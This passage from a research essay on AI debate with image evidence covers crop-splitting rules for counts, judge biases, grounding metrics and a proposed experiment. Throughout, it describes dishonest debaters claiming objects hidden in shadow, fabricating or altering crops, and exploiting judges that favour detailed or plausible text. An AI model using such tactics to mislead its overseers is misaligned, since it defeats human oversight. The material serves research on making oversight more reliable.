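A car that straddles a cut could be counted twice or not at all, so the rules must assign every car to exactly one piece. A simple rule is to assign each car to the piece containing the centre of the smallest upright box around its visible part. If the centre is exactly on a cut, the car belongs to the piece on the right or below.

Suppose the first cut is at 2,048 pixels and a car stretches from 2,040 to 2,070. Its centre is at 2,055, so the car counts on the right. The debaters should work out the centre from the whole photo, because a crop that cut the car in two would shift it. For the same reason, the last crop should show a margin of at least one car's length around the square, with the square's border drawn in. If a centre is too close to the line to call, the debaters can agree where that car belongs before either gives a count.

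Fetrat Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis (2024), in *LVLM-Count*, solved the same problem with curved cuts. Their software, built to help models count, finds the objects, computes a mask for each, and looks for a path across the image that avoids them all. Dividing photos this way reduced GPT-4o's average error from 25.6 objects to 17.9 on a test set of 1,190 photos. In a debate, though, curved cuts would require the judge to trust a detector and a segmentation model, neither of which the centre rule needs.

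They also found that models usually counted accurately up to about 20 objects and got worse beyond that. Newer models probably do better, but a weak judge is still more likely to be right about three cars than about 212. For the same reason, an honest debater should count small squares first and add them up, so that it already has consistent numbers for every cut.

### Where halving fails

If the total is false, the arithmetic guarantees a false count in some small square, but the judge may not be able to recognise it. A dishonest debater will claim extra cars where they are hard to rule out, such as under trees or in deep shadow. The last crop then shows a dark shape that may or may not be a car, and enlarging it doesn't help.

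One remedy is to make the debaters separate clear cases from doubtful ones before the first cut. A might then claim 205 clear cars and seven possible ones, and B might have left out the same seven shapes. In that case, they agree about what is visible, and the photo can't show which total is right.

Objects that hide each other cause similar trouble. On 100 crowded photos of penguins, GPT-4o's average error was 35.2 birds, and it fell only to 26.8 when Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues divided the photos into pieces. Models also occasionally reported objects in pieces that contained none. A model judge should therefore have to mark every object it counts in the last square, just as the debaters do.

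A and B may also see the same van but disagree about whether it counts as a car, and no crop will settle that. Whoever sets the question should decide in advance whether to count vans, trailers and cars that are partly outside the frame. Otherwise, a debater could include vans in its total and then deny having counted them when the opponent reaches a square with a van in it.

### Getting the judge to look before deciding

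Every branch of this procedure ends with a judge looking at a crop and answering a small question. If the judge is a model, the order in which it looks, reads and decides may affect its answer.

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a model to compare two responses to a request that involves images. The model first describes the images. It then lists the claims in each response, marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its description, assesses both responses against criteria for the task, and finally scores them. The description comes first because models attend less to an image as they write more text, so a score at the end of a long discussion may depend very little on the picture. A judge that reads a long debate before looking at the crop probably runs the same risk.

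The evidence for the order itself is modest. When Kumar and colleagues told an untrained model to follow these steps, the share of verdicts that matched the preference labels rose from 62.4% to 66.2% for edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% for visual reasoning. Each test had 500 comparisons, so both gains could be due to chance. After training, the model reached 77.0% on the full benchmark and beat Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model. But training also rewarded correct verdicts and consistency, so we can't tell from that figure how much the early description contributed.

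The consistency reward addressed the model's bias toward the first response, which it had been choosing about twice as often as the second, although each was equally likely to be better. Kumar and colleagues swapped the two responses and rewarded the model if it preferred the same one in both orders. Whoever runs a debate can do the same check without training the judge, by showing it the two debaters' crops in both orders. If the ruling changes, the claim should count as undecided.

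This model already has both responses in its input when it describes the images, so they could influence its description. A debate system can be stricter and send the judge only the crop and a neutral question, such as "Which lamps are lit, and what colour are they?", before showing it either debater's claim. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) includes a prompt that would suit the next step. It instructs the model to list the visual evidence and the text's claims separately, state whether they conflict, and give priority to the visual evidence if they do. The judge should have the crop in its input throughout, because its first description may have left out the disputed detail.

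In *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, Hu and Liu tested asking a model a separate true-or-false question about each candidate instead of having it choose among several at once. If exactly one answer was "true", they accepted that candidate. If several were "true", the model chose among those, and if none was, it chose among all the candidates.

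In one test, GPT-4o had to find the object that matched a description, with about five candidate boxes per photo. It was right 62.1% of the time when it chose directly, 63.6% when it took a majority vote of three choices, and 71.7% with separate questions. On maps, separate questions raised its accuracy from 78.3% to 84.5%. In a test that asked which animal was in a particular cell, drawing a grid on the image raised accuracy from 47.2% to 92.2%, and Hu and Liu raised it to 95.0% by adding separate questions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may need less help.

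The pattern of answers could also help a judge decide when to rule a claim undecidable. When exactly one box was "true", GPT-4o found the right object 80.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% when several were "true" and 54.8% when none was. In the street debate, the system could ask separately whether the lit lamp is red and whether it is green. If the judge answers "true" to both or "false" to both, it shouldn't pick a winner from that crop. Hu and Liu have the model choose anyway, which makes sense for a benchmark but not for settling a disputed fact.

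On a difficult jigsaw task, accuracy was 56.8% when the model was told to answer "false" whenever it was uncertain, 52.8% without that instruction, and 51.6% when it chose directly. In a debate, this instruction makes the question's wording matter. If the judge is unsure and the question is "Is there a cyclist?", the answer "false" goes against the debater who claimed to see one. If the statement is "There is no cyclist", the same doubt produces a ruling that there is one. The question should always state the claim of the debater with the burden of proof.

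### Checking an argument one step at a time

*CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's reasoning after the model has written it. A small classifier decides which steps depend on the image. For each of those steps, a detector finds the relevant region and a vision-language model describes what is there. The first model then answers the question again, using its original reasoning and these descriptions. This resembles the first steps of the debate procedure, except that nothing is disputed and the system checks every visual step.

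Yi and Shang tested the system with three models on five sets of questions. It raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points over the same models reasoning step by step without checks. When they gave the checker the whole image instead of a region, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points on questions about everyday scenes and hardly at all on the others they tried. They note that the system doesn't rewrite the reasoning, so accurate descriptions may not fix an argument that started in the wrong direction.

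The checker reads the statement it is checking before it describes the region. This helped slightly in Yi and Shang's experiments, probably by telling the checker what to look for. But it would be risky in a debate, where the statement may be a false suggestion about the image. Asking the checker a neutral question would be safer.

### What weaker judges do with a good objection

Two studies from 2026 measured how judges respond to debaters more capable than themselves. Neither tested visual evidence, so they can only suggest how a judge might treat an image crop.

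In a study of code and logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. When they removed all later rebuttals from the three pairings where debate helped, 94–99% of the verdicts stayed the same. If image debates work similarly, a claim, a crop and one good counter-crop may be enough to settle most disputes. Halving a count takes more turns, but each one narrows the question, whereas a rebuttal often repeats an argument. The study measured only verdicts, so later rounds might still help train debaters.

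Elasky and colleagues give an example of a judge checking an objection. A program was supposed to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to *s*. The program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because the smallest sum is 5. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

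In another debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge, a smaller model, wrote in its table of checks that the program had a special rule for 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge confidently rejected the objection. A judge could misdescribe a crop in the same way, writing that the signal faces the main road to fit its verdict.

This was common in the two pairings where debate didn't help. In those pairings, the judge had done its own checking in 61–82% of correct verdicts after hearing only the proposer, but in just 16–53% after also hearing a critic. In the pairings where debate did help, the share with a critic was at least 91%. Anyone planning an image debate could test for something similar on photos with known answers by recording whether the judge's reasons mention details that are in the crop but not in either debater's text.

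Telling a judge to be sceptical is not a reliable fix. Elasky and colleagues first used a prompt that encouraged scepticism, but it made one judge reject many more correct answers without making its approvals much more reliable. An instruction such as "if uncertain, answer false" needs the same kind of test before it is used in a debate.

The second study, by Carro and colleagues, compared people with models as judges of debates about unfamiliar technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. People became more accurate after a debate, as described earlier, but not after a consultancy, when their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results for model judges were mixed, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they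 lack, rather than when it has to change their minds, but they didn't test this directly.

Their results also support letting judges decline to rule. Of the human judgments made after reading a debate, 61.3% were correct. People reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in only 27.6% of the judgments, and 75.0% of those were correct. A judge who ruled only when confident would make fewer mistakes but leave most claims undecided, so this option suits disputes in which a wrong ruling is worse than none.

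If several judges look at the same crop, they should probably vote without discussing it first. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among people after a debate made almost no difference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A copy that disagreed with the other two often switched to their answer even when its own was right.

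## Testing whether the judge used the image

A judge can reach the right verdict about a photo without using the photo. If the honest debater also writes the better argument, a judge who always picks the better argument will be as accurate as one who checks every crop. Their verdicts differ only when the dishonest debater writes the better argument.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave models a question about an image and two answers, and compared the models' choices with people's. When they removed the image, GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and none of the six models lost much more than 4 points on either of two benchmarks. The models mostly chose the answer with more explanation, facts or examples. On one benchmark, the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of cases, so this usually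 worked. When Zou and colleagues raised that share to half, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. In one example, the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about the name of a park. In one answer, the name was correctly described as not visible. The other gave an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, answered that the image didn't show a name.

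Those judges are now old, but many newer ones have a similar weakness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the image, question and answer the same and added a plausible explanation. Across 14 judges, the average share of wrong answers rejected fell from 42% to about 29%. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers. Two judges instead rejected more wrong answers: Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2 to 6 points, depending on the kind of explanation, and GPT-5.6 Luna by 6 to 11.

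Marking the image made judges even less likely to reject wrong answers. In a separate test, they rejected 73% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50% when a red box also marked the object that the answer named. The boxes marked those objects accurately. A debater who boxes a green shop sign could benefit in the same way.

A model can also sometimes infer the answer from the question's text. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without any X-rays, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark.

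### Blank, swapped and edited images

The simplest control is to replace the image with a blank one and see whether the verdict changes. If only 7% of verdicts change, the image can't have changed accuracy by more than 7 points. But a large number of changed verdicts doesn't show that the judge used the details of the real image, since it might reject everything when the image is blank. The experimenter should also send the blank image without comment, because Asadi and colleagues found that telling a model the image is missing changes how it answers.

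Another control swaps in an image from a different question. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tried both controls on nine judges. The four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank, but 57% when it was the wrong image. This suggests they reacted partly to whether there was an image. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges that label sentences. Attaching an image changed 15.9% of the labels when the image fitted the sentence and 14.7% when it was misleading.

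A swapped image can also confuse a judge for reasons largely unrelated to the disputed detail. Kumar and colleagues found that an untrained model was most consistent with the right images, less consistent with blank ones, and least consistent with swapped ones. They suggest that the model accurately described the wrong scene, and that this description then conflicted with the responses it was judging.

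A more precise control changes only the detail that decides the question. In the street photo, an experimenter could darken the red lamp and light the green one. "The light is green" would then be true, and a judge that relied on the lamp should change its verdict.

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 687 pairs of images like this, in which a small edit reverses the answer to the same question. Among pairs where the model got at least one image right, GPT-4o gave the same answer to both 51% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 6%, so newer models are much better at following such edits. Several models did worse when the edited image came later in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus got both images right in 80% of pairs when it saw them separately, but in 49% when it saw them one after the other. A judge should therefore see each version in a fresh conversation. The models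 in this study were answering questions themselves, and judging somebody else's claim may be harder.

### The Verdict Grounding Score

Khanbayov and Kurban used edits of this kind to test judges. For each image, they took a correct explanation of the answer and changed one visual detail to make a false version that reads equally well. They then edited the image so that the false version became true. The judge assessed the false explanation with the original image, with the edited image, and with a harmless copy that they had re-encoded without changing its content. The Verdict Grounding Score combines the results:

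Verdict Grounding Score = share of verdicts that change after the truth-flipping edit − share that change after the harmless re-encoding

The subtraction corrects for judges whose verdicts change after any small alteration. A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. A judge that is always wrong can also score 1 because its verdict changes every time, so the score measures use of the image rather than accuracy.

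Their second measure, the detection rate, uses only the original image. It is the share of cases in which the judge scores the correct explanation higher than the false one. If the two explanations read equally well, a judge who ignores the image can't be expected to detect more than half of the errors.

A low Verdict Grounding Score may mean only that the judge missed the edit. Suppose a judge can see that the lamp in the original street photo is red, but can't make out the dim green lamp in the edited photo. It rejects "the light is green" for both photos. A judge that never looked at either photo could do the same. The detection rate can distinguish these two judges because it doesn't depend on the edited photo.

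Khanbayov and Kurban show how to calculate the size of this effect. Under their assumptions, the detection rate equals the share of original images on which the judge reads the detail correctly. The share of verdicts that change after the truth-flipping edit equals the share of edited images that it reads correctly. The difference between these two shares is the edit-miss rate:

edit-miss rate = detection rate − Verdict Grounding Score − share of verdicts that change after re-encoding

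GPT-4o had an average detection rate of 0.65 and an average Verdict Grounding Score of 0.43. Harmless re-encoding changed about 0.09 of its verdicts, so its edit-miss rate was 0.65 − 0.43 − 0.09 = 0.13. That means it read the detail correctly in about 65% of the original images and 52% of the edited ones. Someone who saw only the 0.43 would underestimate how well it reads unedited images, which are the kind it would normally judge.

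The 0.13 is less precise than it looks because the average gives a set of 16 images the same weight as a set of 104. About two-thirds of the 0.09 comes from four verdicts on the set of 16. On the two larger sets alone, GPT-4o's edit-miss rate was about 0.22.

### Results for nine judges

The images came from four existing collections: 100 charts from ChartQA, 104 images from HallusionBench, 16 bar charts from MathVista and 22 maps from ScienceQA. The table shows each judge's results averaged over the four collections.

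| Judge | Detection rate | Verdict Grounding Score | Edit-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

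The detection rate matched or exceeded the Verdict Grounding Score in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and collection, and exceeded it in all 18 that used the two larger collections. In those two collections, the typical judge correctly read about half as many details after the edit as before it.

Khanbayov and Kurban count six combinations as false alarms, where a Verdict Grounding Score below 0.20 suggests that the judge ignored the image but a detection rate above 0.5 shows that it didn't. Some are close calls, such as the two with detection rates of 0.56 and 0.58 on HallusionBench, where open-weight judges that received no image scored up to 0.60. Only two of the six seem to be clear false alarms, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, with a detection rate of 0.71 and a Verdict Grounding Score of 0.19.

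The other is Llama-3.2-Vision on the maps, with a detection rate of 1.00 and a Verdict Grounding Score of 0.00. Each map highlighted a US state, and the explanation named its capital. The judge always gave the correct explanation a higher score than the false one. Its average score shifted by 1.7 points out of 10 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold between "accept" and "reject".

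The judge's accept-or-reject verdicts stayed the same even when the map was blank or came from another question, so anyone relying on those verdicts would get no benefit from the image. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that an auditor who relied on the 0.00 would throw away a usable judge. They are partly right, because the judge would be useful in a debate that compared its scores for the two sides. A system that has a judge assess each debater's claim separately should therefore record a numerical score as well as a yes or no.

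Asking a judge what it sees can't replace the detection test. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges sometimes fail to penalise a false description even when they perceive the image correctly.

### How far to trust the numbers

The calculation rests on three main assumptions:

- The image affects the verdict only through the judge's reading of one detail, and whether that reading matches the explanation.
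- The correct and false explanations are equally convincing as text.
- A judge who misreads the original image never happens to read the false value that the experimenters inserted.

The last assumption fails on HallusionBench and MathVista, where the detail has only two possible values, so any misreading gives the false one. The edit-miss rates there, and the averages that include them, are therefore rough. On MathVista, three of the four judges also scored correct explanations about 7 to 9 out of 10 when they ended in "yes" but only 3 to 5 when they ended in "no".

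The maps show how easily text can give away an answer. At first, text-only judges caught nearly every false explanation, partly because they knew the state capitals. When Khanbayov and Kurban removed the state's name, the judges could still reject a false capital because it usually wasn't among the answer options. Fixing this reduced the set from 48 maps to 22, and one text-only judge still had a detection rate of 0.64.

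Eight of the nine judges were a generation behind current models when the paper appeared. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, had the highest Verdict Grounding Score, so current models may do better than most of the judges in the table. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed the pattern before they worked out the theory. They later predicted the same pattern for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it held on all four collections. However, larger edits to the charts didn't reliably change more verdicts, so it's still unclear why judges miss edits.

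### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

Tests like these can also be used in training. *Evidence-RL* (2026) introduced a counterfactual evidence reward, which favours correct answers that depend on the relevant part of the image. In one example, a model counting a car's wheels answered "4" in two attempts. One attempt relied on the fact that cars normally have four wheels, and the other found one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare in the picture. A reward for correctness alone would treat them equally, but the counterfactual reward gave the first 0.11 and the second 0.78.

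The training program starts with a box around an object that probably contains the evidence. It replaces the model's internal representation of that region with an average of its surroundings, and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes:

loss of support = log P(answer, given the full image) − log P(answer, given the image without the region)

It then does the same for three other regions of equal size. A correct answer gets a higher reward if removing the evidence region hurts it more than removing the other regions does.

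Qwen3.5-9B averaged 62.5% across nine benchmarks before training, 61.2% after training with a reward for correctness alone, and 73.8% after training with the evidence reward. The underlying signal is noisy, though. In a test on counting questions, the evidence region mattered more than the other regions in only 63% of cases, and in 40% when the image was blank.

This method also shows which part of the image matters, without requiring anyone to paint a convincing green lamp. But it was used to train question-answering models, not judges, and it has the same ambiguity as the Verdict Grounding Score, because removing the lamp doesn't affect a judge who can't make it out.

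*CARE-3D* (2026), a newer method for questions about three-dimensional scenes, removes the evidence a tool returned but keeps the question and the model's request. In 103 of 317 wrong answers from a model not trained with this method, removing the evidence did not change the answer. A debate system could run a similar test by deleting a crop from the record and leaving the arguments unchanged.

### A proposed trial of visual evidence in debate

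The proposed design below compares five conditions on the same photos. No published experiment seems to have tested all five together. In every condition, the judge sees the question, both possible answers and a copy of the photo too small for the judge to make out the disputed detail.

| Condition | What else the judge gets | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Nothing | How well the judge does without help |
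| Consultancy | One model's argument and verified crops | The value of help from a single model |
| Debate in words | Two opposing arguments | The value of arguments without visual evidence |
| Debate with unverified crops | Arguments and pictures that the debaters supply | The value of visual evidence that may be false |
| Debate with verified crops | Arguments and crops that the system cuts | The value of guaranteed evidence |

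Comparing the two debates with crops shows how much verification matters. The judge gets verified crops in both consultancy and the last condition, so comparing those shows how much having an opponent matters.

Each photo should have two versions with opposite answers, such as one with a red light and one with a green light. The system picks one at random and uses it in all five conditions. A judge who ignores the photo should be right about half the time, however plausible one answer sounds. The original version should also get a harmless edit elsewhere in the image, so that signs of editing don't reveal the answer. People should check the edits before the trial. Khanbayov and Kurban required 95% of edits to be valid and dropped a collection of everyday photos that reached only 70%, so preparing the photos may be the hardest part.

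In each debate, one debater has to defend the false answer. Before the debate, the system should ask both debaters what the photo shows, so that fabrications can be told apart from hallucinations. Models that normally try to be truthful may drift towards agreeing with each other, which is why Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stick to a consistent line of argument. When crops are unverified, the debater defending the false answer also needs permission and tools to alter a crop or take one from another photo. If it never does so, the trial can't show what verification prevents. The judge should know the rules in each condition.

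The consultant should defend the false answer half the time. That rule makes consultancy a weak baseline, so some extra runs should let the consultant choose its answer, as Elasky and colleagues did.

Every debate should run twice, with the debaters swapping answers the second time, so that the more persuasive model doesn't always defend the correct answer. The order in which the judge reads their arguments should also vary. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in each round, because earlier work found that judges can favour the second speaker. No human judge should see the same photo twice.

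**Sample size.** The number of photos depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how often two conditions disagree about whether the verdict is right:

photos needed ≈ 7.85 × share of photos with different results ÷ (difference in accuracy)²

If two conditions give different results on 20% of photos, detecting a 5-point difference between them takes about 630 photos (7.85 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05²). The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three main comparisons need a stricter threshold, which raises the total to about 840 photos. At that threshold, a 10-point difference would need about 210. A small pilot can estimate how often the two conditions give different results, assumed here to be 20%. The two debates on each photo, with sides swapped, count as one observation because their results are related.

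After a debate with verified crops, the system can replay the debate to a fresh copy of the judge using the other version of the photo, keeping every word the same and cutting each crop again from the recorded coordinates. If the judge relied on the lamp, its verdict should change. The system should also replay the debate with a re-encoded photo, with blank crops, and without the crop that shows the disputed detail. To measure detection, it can show the judge the original crop and ask it to score "the lit lamp is red" and "the lit lamp is green" separately. With 200 photos, the detection rate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

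The edit has to contradict A's whole argument. If A wrote that the top lamp is lit, changing that lamp from red to green would leave that part of the argument true. The edit should instead turn off the top lamp and light the bottom one.

**Results to report.** Accuracy should come with confidence intervals for the differences between conditions, based on photos that every condition completed. The report should also give:

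- how often the judge believed a lying consultant and how often it rejected an honest one
- how often the liar won, particularly when its argument was the more detailed one
- the Verdict Grounding Score, detection rate, edit-miss rate and share of verdicts that changed after re-encoding
- how often liars altered crops, and how often the opponent or judge noticed
- how often neither debater showed the disputed detail
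- the number of undecided verdicts and failed runs, and the cost of each condition

With little extra work, the system can also show the judge the verified crops without the arguments. If the judge is just as accurate this way, the debaters helped by choosing where to look, and their arguments did not improve the verdict.
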